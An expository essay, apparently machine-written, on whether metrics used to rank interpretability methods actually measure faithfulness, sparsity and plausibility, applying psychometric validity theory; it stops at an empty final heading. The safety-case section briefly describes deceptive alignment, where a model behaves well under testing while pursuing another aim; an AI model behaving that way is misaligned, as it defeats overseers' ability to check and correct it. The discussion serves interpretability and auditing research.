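# Construct Validity of the Metrics Used to Rank Interpretability Methods

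## Interpretability metrics and what it means for one to be valid

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. An interpretability method is a procedure that produces an explanation of a model's behaviour or internal computation. There are many such methods, they often give different explanations of the same output, and there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers therefore use metrics, which are rules for assigning a number to an explanation or a whole method, and rank the methods by their scores.

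Much of this scoring concerns faithfulness, sparsity and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does or computes. Sparsity is how few features or components the explanation uses. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the reasons people give. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, much as psychologists can't directly observe anxiety or intelligence. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after.

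The validity of these metrics matters in practice because they can rank the same methods differently. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven text datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. On one of these, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, it compares three ways of scoring how much each word mattered to a single network. These are attention (the weights the network puts on words as it combines them), gradients (how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each word) and LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text). Attention agreed best with the human markings, scoring 0.417, followed by gradients at 0.385 and LIME at 0.280. On a faithfulness score the order was reversed, with LIME at 0.187, gradients at 0.142 and attention at 0.129.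 Choosing a method from these results requires first deciding which metric to trust, and more scores of the same kind will not settle that.

### What the methods produce

LIME, gradients and attention all produce feature attributions, which assign each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. A selected rationale is a related kind of explanation, a snippet of the input that supposedly accounts for the output. If a network classifies a film review as negative, the rationale might be only the words "a tedious mess".

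A single artificial neuron in a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that represents the model's internal activity *x* as a combination of a few active units, called latents, out of many thousands or millions available. An encoder turns *x* into a long list of latent values, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of *x* from that list. Researchers then label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

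A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. When a sentence describes Mary and John going to a shop and John handing a drink to somebody, the model fills in "Mary" as the recipient. Researchers traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts both this circuit and the SAEs of 2024 among the milestones of mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms.

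### How the metrics work

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,459 papers in *Unifying VXAI* and found more than 400 metrics in 362 of them, counting only metrics that need no new experiment on human subjects. Many were minor variants of one another, so they merged them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly target faithfulness (which the review calls fidelity) and twelve target plausibility. At least half of the groups are based on five or fewer sources, and few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score.

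Most tests of faithfulness share one idea, ablation: remove or replace part of the input, or part of the model's internal activity, and see what changes. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Write p(·) for the probability the model gives to its original answer, *x* for the full input and *r* for the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

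Suppose a model answers "forest" with probability 0.90. The probability drops to 0.30 when the rationale is deleted and to 0.80 when only the rationale is kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.60, which is good because a high score means that removing the words greatly lowered the probability. Sufficiency is 0.10, which is also good because a low score means that the words alone nearly restored the original probability. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score with this formula means a more sufficient rationale. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its answer after losing the words that supposedly drove it.

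Feature attributions need an extra step because they rank all the words without selecting any. One option is to keep only a fixed number of top-ranked words. DeYoung and colleagues set that number for each dataset to the average length of the rationales people had marked, so the score depends partly on human annotations even though it is meant to concern only the model. Their other option, which avoids this cut-off, deletes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and averages the drops in probability. The film-review scores above come from this averaged version, in which a random ordering of the words scored 0.058.

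Researchers apply the same logic inside a model. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is a sufficiency test on components instead of words. To test an SAE, they can replace the model's activations with the SAE's approximate reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

For SAEs the usual sparsity metric is L0, the number of latents with a value other than zero, averaged over many inputs. Lower is sparser. It is a blunt count, since a latent at 0.01 adds as much to it as a latent at 50. Concentration measures take the sizes into account. One is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the absolute values from smallest to largest, a_1 to a_d, and compute:

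G = Σ (2k − d − 1) a_k / (d Σ a_k)

The Gini index is 0 when all *d* values are equal and approaches 1 when a single value holds everything. For example, four latents with values 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same L0 as four with values 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 3.97, since all four are nonzero in both sets. The Gini index is 0 for the first set and about 0.74 for the second, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four values. A reader of the second explanation could ignore three of the four latents and lose almost nothing, but L0 counts all four equally.

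Automatic plausibility metrics compare an explanation with reasons that people have marked. Suppose annotators marked four words and a method picked five, with three in common. Intersection over union is the number of shared words divided by the number in either set, here 3/6 = 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only above 0.5, so this rationale does not match. They also use a less strict measure, the token-level F1 score, which combines precision (P, the 3 of the method's 5 words that are right) with recall (R, the 3 of the 4 marked words that it found). The formula is 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.67 here. For methods that rank words without selecting any, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the marked words are near the top of the ranking. Attention scored highest on the film reviews by this last measure.

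The human standard is also inconsistent. DeYoung and colleagues measured chance-corrected agreement between annotators and found that it ranged from 0.62 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 on a fact-checking task. An explanation can also match human reasons perfectly even though the model used something else. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the opposite problem. If a heat map highlights the wrong region of an image, a viewer cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong or accurately reflects a flawed model. Scoring by plausibility therefore penalizes accurate explanations of flawed models, which are the explanations an auditor most needs.

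### Why anyone would rely on such a score

The validity of these metrics matters more when an interpretability result is cited in a safety case than when scores are only used to rank methods in a paper. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The obvious evidence is behavioural, showing that the model behaved well in extensive tests. Barez and colleagues point out that standard behavioural measures, including training on human feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad conduct, are not reliable against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training and testing while it pursues some other aim. Interpretability is attractive here because two models could pass the same tests for different reasons, and evidence from inside the network might distinguish them.

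But suppose a developer makes such an argument by reporting that a method searched the model for signs of deception and found none. The report is useful evidence only if the method gives faithful explanations, and the evidence that it does is likely to be a faithfulness score. If the score measures something else, the argument is flawed, and further testing with the same metric will not reveal the flaw. Barez and colleagues are themselves unsure that current mechanistic methods can detect the failures that behavioural tests miss.

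### Reliability is not validity

Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the measurement with irrelevant details changed. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten measurements of an adult's shoe size will agree almost perfectly, but shoe size is worthless as an intelligence test. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that without valid measures, even results that replicate are uninformative.

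Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, gives reliability a formula. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, carried it over to the automatic metrics that grade machine-written text, which makes their work a useful precedent for interpretability. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

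Here var is the variance across the models (or, for interpretability, the methods) under comparison. Nobody observes T, but the correlation between two sets of scores for the same material estimates the reliability. A deterministic rule such as L0 passes this test automatically when run twice on the same activity. A harder test is whether two halves of the data produce the same ranking.

Repetition cancels only random error. A metric with an unjustified bias towards long explanations will show that bias on every run and in every half of the data, so its reliability will look high. Low reliability is also a problem, because it limits how strongly two metrics can correlate. Xiao and colleagues note that the maximum correlation is the square root of the product of the two metrics' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the maximum is about 0.63, even if both metrics track the same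 construct. Weak agreement between two faithfulness metrics may therefore be due to noise, which researchers need to rule out before concluding that the metrics measure different things.

### Construct validity

The idea of construct validity comes from an American Psychological Association committee that met in the early 1950s to decide what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account. Testers can often check a test against a criterion, which is a separately measured outcome or standard. For example, an employer who uses a test to predict factory output can later measure the output. Construct validation is for cases where no criterion is good enough to define the property being tested. Faithfulness is such a case whenever nobody knows what the model computed.

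Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on being told that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. So Cronbach and Meehl imagine more studies. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders score higher on average than people with no diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though it should correlate with both if it measured ambition. No single result would establish much, but together they fit what a theory of anxiety predicts and fit the ambition theory badly.

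Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predictions a nomological network, a system of laws that tie constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct without any such ties is not scientifically admissible. A faithfulness metric, for example, should give real explanations better scores than random ones, and should give a correct explanation a worse score after someone deliberately corrupts it. If faithful explanations help people predict what a model will do next, the scores should also predict how much each explanation helps. A failed prediction could be the fault of the metric or of the theory of the construct, so one failure seldom leads people to reject a metric, but repeated failures should.

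Cronbach and Meehl also warned against concluding that a test simply "is valid". They wanted to estimate how much of the variation in its scores comes from the construct, and they showed how to set bounds on that share. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share due to creativity is 36 percent. That share would then lie between 36 and 84 percent. This range is wide, but most interpretability metrics lack even that. The same calculation, with explanation length in place of arithmetic knowledge, can estimate how much of the variation in faithfulness scores merely reflects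 length, provided that length should not affect faithfulness.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set more exact requirements for the correlations used as evidence of validity. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not simply track some other construct, so a test can fail by correlating too *highly* with something it should differ from. They also placed reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Much of what researchers report lies in between.

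Different methods are needed because of method variance, which is agreement between scores that comes from a shared measuring procedure rather than a shared construct. Campbell and Fiske found it in nearly all the data they examined. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on who was rating, and how, than on courtesy. To expose method variance, Campbell and Fiske proposed a table of correlations among several constructs, each measured in several ways.

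Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both remove words from a text, which gives the model an input unlike most of its training data, and both use the same output probability. If they agree, that may be because both measure faithfulness, or because both measure how much broken sentences disrupt this particular model. Agreement between comprehensiveness and a test that leaves the input intact would be much stronger evidence that comprehensiveness measures faithfulness.

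By 1995 the framework had expanded to cover how people use scores. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations *and actions* based on a score. On this view, validity is a property of those interpretations and actions rather than of the test. A comprehensiveness score might therefore be a good reason to choose LIME over attention for debugging a film-review classifier, even if it is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden aims.

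Messick named two ways an interpretation of a score can go wrong, and both apply readily to interpretability metrics. Construct underrepresentation means the measure is too narrow. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures only which input words matter, not what the network does with them afterwards. Construct-irrelevant variance means something irrelevant affects the score, as when poor readers who know their history lose marks on a history exam because it is written in difficult prose. The model's trouble with broken sentences is a source of such variance. A metric can have both faults at once, and Messick thought every assessment is open to both.

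### The rival view: validity as causation

Psychologists have not agreed on a single definition of validity, as Bandalos (2018) reports in the textbook *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) dissent most sharply in *The Concept of Validity*. For them, the only requirements for a valid test are that the property it is supposed to measure exists and that differences in that property cause differences in the scores. Their definition does not include nomological networks, or the uses and consequences of a test.

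The argument for such a minimal view starts from the weakness of correlations as evidence. Everything in psychology correlates a little with everything else, so too many different attributes can fit a loose network of expected correlations. If intelligence is defined as whatever rises with general knowledge and falls with crime, a decent upbringing also fits the definition. A network can also be consistent even if the property at its center does not exist. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to focus more on the process by which the attribute affects the score, and less on how the attribute relates to others.

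This standard is hard to meet in psychology because experimenters can't raise a person's intelligence by ten points and see whether the test score changes. Interpretability researchers can run this kind of experiment. They can train a model to rely on a known clue, take a correct explanation of its behavior, make that explanation gradually less accurate, and see whether the score worsens. They can also damage the model's weights, leave the explanation unchanged, and check the score again. Since these causal experiments are available, it would be odd to rely on correlations alone.

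The causal definition is too weak to support a ranking alone. A metric could satisfy both conditions even if faithfulness caused only a tiny part of the variation and explanation length caused the rest, and it would then rank methods largely by length. How far to trust a ranking depends on the share of the variation that comes from faithfulness, and Cronbach and Meehl's brackets and Campbell and Fiske's discriminant evidence remain the right tools for estimating it. The two camps define "validity" differently, but someone choosing a metric needs both the causal camp's experiments and the other camp's correlations.

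Condition (a) is the causal view's most demanding requirement. The property L0 measures clearly exists, because it is just the number of active latents, though a low count may not make an explanation easier to understand. Plausibility exists in people's judgements. It is less clear that faithfulness is a single property. One researcher may call an explanation faithful if the words it lists are enough to produce the answer, and another only if it names the steps the network actually took. Cronbach and Meehl described the same difficulty with psychological tests. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assaults and another includes repressed hostility, then evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not.

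## Why definitions of faithfulness rank the same explanations differently

Suppose a model reads the film review "Brilliant, never dull" and gives the answer "positive" a probability of 0.90. One explanation of this answer highlights only the word "brilliant", and another highlights only "never". To compare them, a researcher runs the model on parts of the review:

| What the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
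|---|---|
| Brilliant, never dull | 0.90 |
| Brilliant | 0.85 |
| Never dull | 0.80 |
| Never | 0.30 |
| Brilliant, dull | 0.40 |

Sufficiency (lower is better) is 0.05 for "brilliant" alone and 0.60 for "never" alone, which makes "brilliant" the more faithful explanation. Comprehensiveness (higher is better) is 0.10 for deleting "brilliant" and 0.50 for deleting "never", which reverses the ranking. Both results are correct. "Brilliant" is nearly enough to produce the model's answer by itself, but deleting it has little effect because "never dull" is almost enough too. "Never" is useless by itself, but deleting it leaves a bare "dull", which changes the answer.

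Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations of the same output that the metrics rank in strictly opposite orders. Because one reversal is enough, a proof of rank non-equivalence does not show how often two metrics disagree in practice, which correlation studies can examine.

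Shanklin and colleagues prove the point without the negation that might make the film review seem contrived. In their model, adding a feature never lowers the score. The model has four features, and the score is 20 when all are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof compares three feature attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, it uses the two top-ranked features of each attribution as the rationale. It also includes a third metric, infidelity, which is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict changes in the score.

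| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different set of attributions first. The attributions in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing each feature on its own, but they come last on the other two metrics. This is because features 1 and 2 have the largest individual effects but do very little as a pair. The model scores 1 with only those two features present and 6 with only features 3 and 4.

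### One formula for eight metrics

To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues write each metric as a combination of three choices:

Faith(e) = A over x′ ~ ν of ℓ(x, x′)

Here *e* is the explanation and *x* is the original input. The comparisons, ν, are the altered inputs x′ given to the model. The assessment, ℓ, measures how well the model's response to one altered input fits the explanation. The aggregation, A, combines these measurements into a single score, usually by averaging.

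Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison, the input without the rationale *r*. With p for the model's probability, as before:

- comparison: x′ = x without r
- assessment: ℓ = p(x) − p(x′)
- aggregation: the mean, here of one number

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses many comparisons. Each one subtracts a random change *I* from the input. Writing φ for the list of attributions:

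- comparison: x′ = x − I
- assessment: ℓ = −(p(x) − p(x′) − φ·I)²
- aggregation: the mean

The product φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and sums the results to give the predicted drop in probability. The minus sign makes higher scores better. Suppose a method gives "never" an attribution of 0.30, and the change *I* is the deletion of that word. The actual drop is 0.50, so the squared error is 0.04. Comprehensiveness uses the explanation only to choose which words to delete, so it does not depend on the value 0.30 as long as "never" ends up in the rationale.

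Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics like this, and require each rewritten version to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. The metrics fall into three groups:

- Correspondence metrics check whether the attributions predict or track changes in the model's score. Infidelity belongs here. So does the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, which resets random sets of features to a baseline value and correlates the drop in the score with the sum of those features' attributions.
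- Dependence metrics, such as comprehensiveness, check whether the score moves when someone disturbs the features that the explanation picks out.
- Retained-support metrics, such as sufficiency, check whether the score stays high when only those features remain, or stays the same when the other features change.

Metrics can disagree even within a group. Doubling every attribution in an exactly correct explanation worsens its infidelity but leaves its faithfulness correlation unchanged, because correlation ignores scale. Among the dependence metrics, comprehensiveness rewards only drops in probability, whereas the prediction gap on important features rewards any change in either direction. If removing a word makes the model *more* confident, that word counts against the explanation under comprehensiveness and in its favour under the prediction gap.

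*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) already treated faithfulness metrics as bundles of choices. It sorted them by the errors they catch: leaving out a feature that matters, including one that doesn't, or both. It also pointed out that users care about different errors. A patient who acts on a list of ways to reduce cardiac risk needs every item on the list to matter. A scientist looking for new protein interactions can weed out false leads but can't recover a real interaction that the explanation omits. An auditor searching a model for signs of deception has much the same problem as the scientist.

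### Rival concepts, different claims or noise

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why faithfulness metrics disagree. Researchers may have different concepts of faithfulness, and so disagree about what kind of fact an explanation has to match. They may share one concept but specify it differently, because the concept leaves some choices open. Or they may agree on the exact quantity but measure it with different errors.

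They attribute most of the disagreement to different specifications. All eight metrics measure accuracy by how the model's output responds to altered inputs, but they differ in the claim assigned to the explanation, the inputs that claim covers and how the results are combined. Measurement error can't explain this disagreement, since the rewritten metrics reproduce the originals exactly and still define different quantities.

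Only a definite claim can be accurate, and a highlighted word is not a definite claim. Highlighting "brilliant" could mean that this word is enough for the answer, which is nearly true, or that the answer depends on it, which is nearly false. Attributions could likewise be forecasts of how the score will change, a ranking of features by importance, or just a way to pick the top few. Requiring accuracy does not specify which of these a method's user has in mind.

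This simpler argument is convincing. The case against rival concepts is weaker, because the formula partly assumes its conclusion. It covers only metrics calculated from the model's output scores, so every metric that fits it will share that standard. Shanklin and colleagues describe a rival concept, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. No metric for that concept could fit the formula. If two networks gave the same score on every input, all eight metrics would give identical results for the same explanation, even if the networks computed their answers in completely different ways. That may be harmless for film reviews, but interpretability was appealing for a safety case because models can behave identically for different reasons. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and the possibility of rival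 concepts remains open for circuits.

Measurement error also deserves more weight as an explanation for these disagreements. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) ranked eight attribution methods on small photographs, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. These tests roughly correspond to dependence and retained support. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, but much of the disagreement came from how the tests filled the gaps, not from a difference in what they measure. Painting removed pixels a constant colour leaves a silhouette, and a network that saw only the silhouettes could classify the photographs with almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network that saw the full images. When Rong and colleagues filled each gap with a noisy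 average of the neighbouring pixels, the correlation rose to 0.61.

They do not think the correlation should necessarily rise to 1, since one method may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) goes further and argues that the conflict is inherent, because features share information. If the important and unimportant pixels both reveal the answer, removing either set will have little effect. This does happen, as with "brilliant" and "never dull". But it can't be the full explanation, because the photographs contained the same shared information before and after the filling changed, and the correlation still rose from about 0 to about 0.6.

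### What a low correlation can show

If Shanklin and colleagues are right, a low correlation between two faithfulness metrics need not mean that either is invalid. Convergent evidence requires two measures of the same construct, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, so an explanation can score well on one and badly on the other even when both metrics work as intended.

Even if a score tracks nothing at all, its inventor can explain its poor correlation with other metrics by saying that it captures a different aspect of faithfulness. Researchers can rule out this excuse by testing the same claim with different procedures. For example, to test whether the model's answer depends on "never", they can delete the word, replace it with a neutral one, or rewrite the review without it. If these procedures rank explanations very differently, and the scores are reliable enough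 to agree, at least one of the procedures is flawed. Correlations between metrics from different groups need more cautious interpretation, whether they are high or low, because even a high one might reflect only method variance.

Combining the scores does not avoid the choice either. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). It measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, where necessity is high if disturbing the explanation changes the answer. If a classifier answers "yes" whenever a graph contains at least one edge, then any single edge of a triangle is a perfectly sufficient explanation. But disturbing that edge changes nothing, because two others remain, so its necessity is zero and so is the combined score. Only an explanation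 that includes all three edges has a necessity above zero. Using the combined score therefore assumes that an explanation should cover all the possible causes of the answer, and that assumption needs to be justified.

### Who decides what an explanation claims?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already complained that the field had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. They found three assumptions behind the existing tests: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that different parts of the input contribute independently. "Never dull" is a counterexample to the third. Treating the eight output-based metrics as evidence about a model's internal reasoning requires the first assumption, which an auditor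 worried about deception can't make. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the assumptions. They also thought that perfect faithfulness was probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They asked instead for graded criteria for deciding when a method is faithful *enough* for a given use.

Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Its evidence comes from two-part models, in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation, because the predictor had nothing else to go on. But the selector can make the decision itself and pass it on in code, for example by picking words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for the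 other. To test whether such a code was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one model's selections from film reviews, it reached 69 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, as they acknowledge, but the accepted definition of faithfulness doesn't rule that out.

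They list eight different claims that a highlight could stand for, among them that the text supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision, and that it contains all the information behind the decision. They would add a requirement that the model's actual process match the one people will naturally infer from the explanation. This differs from plausibility because the goal is for people to understand the process correctly, whether or not they find the explanation convincing. But nobody can then fully specify the metric without knowing how readers interpret highlights. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the requirement is incomplete, but they look for the missing claim in the purpose of the explanation and the rules that govern it.

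### Credit denials as a test case

US lenders that deny someone credit must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the regulation requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so faithfulness here is a legal duty. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history. A factor's Shapley value is the average effect of switching it from one profile's value to the other's, taken over every order in which the factors could be switched. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best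 on a variant of faithfulness correlation.

The setting helps to determine which reference profile to use. The notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who would have qualified. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, which favours a profile that only just passes. The official interpretation includes comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an example of an acceptable method. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its own illustration uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. The legal support is weaker than the rest of the argument, because the official interpretation's other example compares the applicant with the average of *all* applicants. The rules therefore permit a reference near the passing score but do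 not require one.

How to treat factors that interact is much less clear. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 points to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors would. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

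Ranking factors by what would happen if each changed alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, then fixing one alone changes nothing, so this method attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting provides reasons on both sides but no rule for deciding, and they leave the choices of assessment and aggregation for later work. The intended use of an explanation therefore settles only part of the definition of faithfulness, even when a statute, an official interpretation and a worked-out procedure are all available, and most uses of interpretability have none of these.

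### What sparsity claims

A sparsity score has a definite meaning, but it is about the explanation alone. Bhatt and colleagues define the complexity of an attribution by its entropy. If P_i is feature *i*'s share of the total absolute attribution, then:

complexity = −Σ P_i ln P_i

The entropy of the attribution shares is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and rises to ln *d* when all *d* features have equal shares. Its formula does not include the model's output, and neither do the formulas for L0 and the Gini index.

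A method can therefore have perfect sparsity and no faithfulness. For example, a method could give the first word of every text an attribution of 1 and every other word 0. If a review begins with "The", the explanation is "The". Its complexity is 0, its L0 is 1, and its Gini index is as high as possible for a text of that length. The method gets these scores on every text and for every model, including an untrained one, because it never uses the model. Similarly, if a sparse autoencoder has one latent that is always active at the same value and a decoder that always returns the model's average activity, its L0 is 1 and its explanation is identical for every input. Sparsity also could not qualify as a faithfulness metric under Shanklin and colleagues' formula, which requires the assessment to depend on the model's output.

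Nobody proposes to rank methods by sparsity alone, but researchers need some limit on length to compare sufficiency scores meaningfully, because highlighting an entire review gives a perfect score of 0. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, scores sparsity and faithfulness separately. Azzolin and colleagues show that an explanation can be both sparse and sufficient without being faithful. Suppose one classifier answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another answers "yes" only if every node has an edge. Whenever both answer "yes", the smallest explanations that preserve the answer are the same for both, namely any single edge, so someone who saw only these explanations could not tell the classifiers apart. But when a classifier detects a particular pattern, such as a certain arrangement of atoms in a molecule, the smallest explanation is guaranteed to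 remain sufficient whatever else from the input someone adds back.

Ranking by sparsity can also penalize correct explanations. If a model averages 100 inputs and all have the same value, the correct attribution is spread evenly over all 100. Its complexity is ln 100, or about 4.6, which is the worst possible score. A method that assigned all the attribution to one random input would score 0, the best possible.

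A good sparsity score shows that the reader has less to read, which is only indirect evidence that the explanation is easier to understand. Subhash and colleagues define the property as the mental effort a user needs to understand an explanation, but the formulas they collect measure the explanation's size, and three obscure latents may take more effort than ten obvious ones. Many researchers who train sparse autoencoders also hope that lowering L0 will make the latents correspond to the features the model uses. Testing this stronger hypothesis, which is about the model rather than the reader, requires models whose features are already known.

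## Correlation studies of reliability and agreement

A low correlation between sufficiency and comprehensiveness can mean that they test different claims or that one of them is noisy, so researchers also have to measure reliability to interpret it.

Studies in this area use several coefficients, all of which run from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete agreement). Pearson's coefficient compares the scores themselves, and Spearman's compares only their ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of all possible pairs of explanations that two metrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means the metrics agree on 75 percent of the pairs and disagree on 25 percent.

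### How noise weakens a correlation

Treat each observed score, as before, as a true score plus a random error. If the errors in two metrics are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they spread out both sets of scores without making the two sets move together. The observed correlation is then smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

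Suppose two faithfulness metrics each have a reliability of 0.6 and would correlate at 0.8 if neither had any error. Their observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.48. Someone who saw only the 0.48 might conclude that the metrics measure largely different things, although they measure much the same thing with a lot of error.

The formula can also be reversed, so dividing 0.48 by 0.6 recovers the 0.8. But this correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If a researcher wrongly estimated both reliabilities at 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 1.2, which is impossible. The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is false if two metrics delete the same words and the same garbled sentences distort the model's output in both tests.

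### A worked matrix

A small example shows how Campbell and Fiske's table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, works. Suppose a researcher scores 200 explanations of film-review classifications for faithfulness and plausibility, each in two ways. The first uses formulas, measuring faithfulness by comprehensiveness and plausibility by overlap with the words that people marked. The second asks a language model to grade each explanation from 1 to 10 on each property. All the numbers here are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

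| | Faithfulness, judge | Plausibility, judge | Faithfulness, formula | Plausibility, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Plausibility, judge | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Faithfulness, formula | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Plausibility, formula | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.85) |

Under Campbell and Fiske's rules, correlations between different measures of the same construct should be well above zero. Here they are 0.60 for plausibility, which does well on this rule, and 0.30 for faithfulness, which does poorly. These correlations should also be higher than those between scores that share neither construct nor method, which are 0.20 and 0.25. Both are higher, though faithfulness only slightly.

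The next, stricter rule is that a score should correlate more strongly with another measure of its own construct than with a different construct measured by the same method. The judge's faithfulness grades fail badly, because they correlate 0.30 with the faithfulness formula and 0.70 with the judge's plausibility grades. The plausibility grades also fail, because they correlate 0.60 with the plausibility formula and 0.70 with the judge's faithfulness grades. Both formulas pass, since they correlate only 0.15 with each other. The last rule is that the constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them, but checking it takes at least three constructs.

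The judge seems to grade both properties of an explanation from one general impression, much as the schoolchildren in the 1934 study did with courtesy and honesty. Correcting the 0.30 for unreliability raises it only to 0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.35, so noise does not explain the weak result for faithfulness. The matrix also does not show that the comprehensiveness formula measures faithfulness. The formula might be right and the judge wrong, or neither might measure faithfulness. Without the judge's grades, the researcher would have had no evidence either way, because the cells that compare different methods would have been empty.

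### Saliency metrics on small photographs

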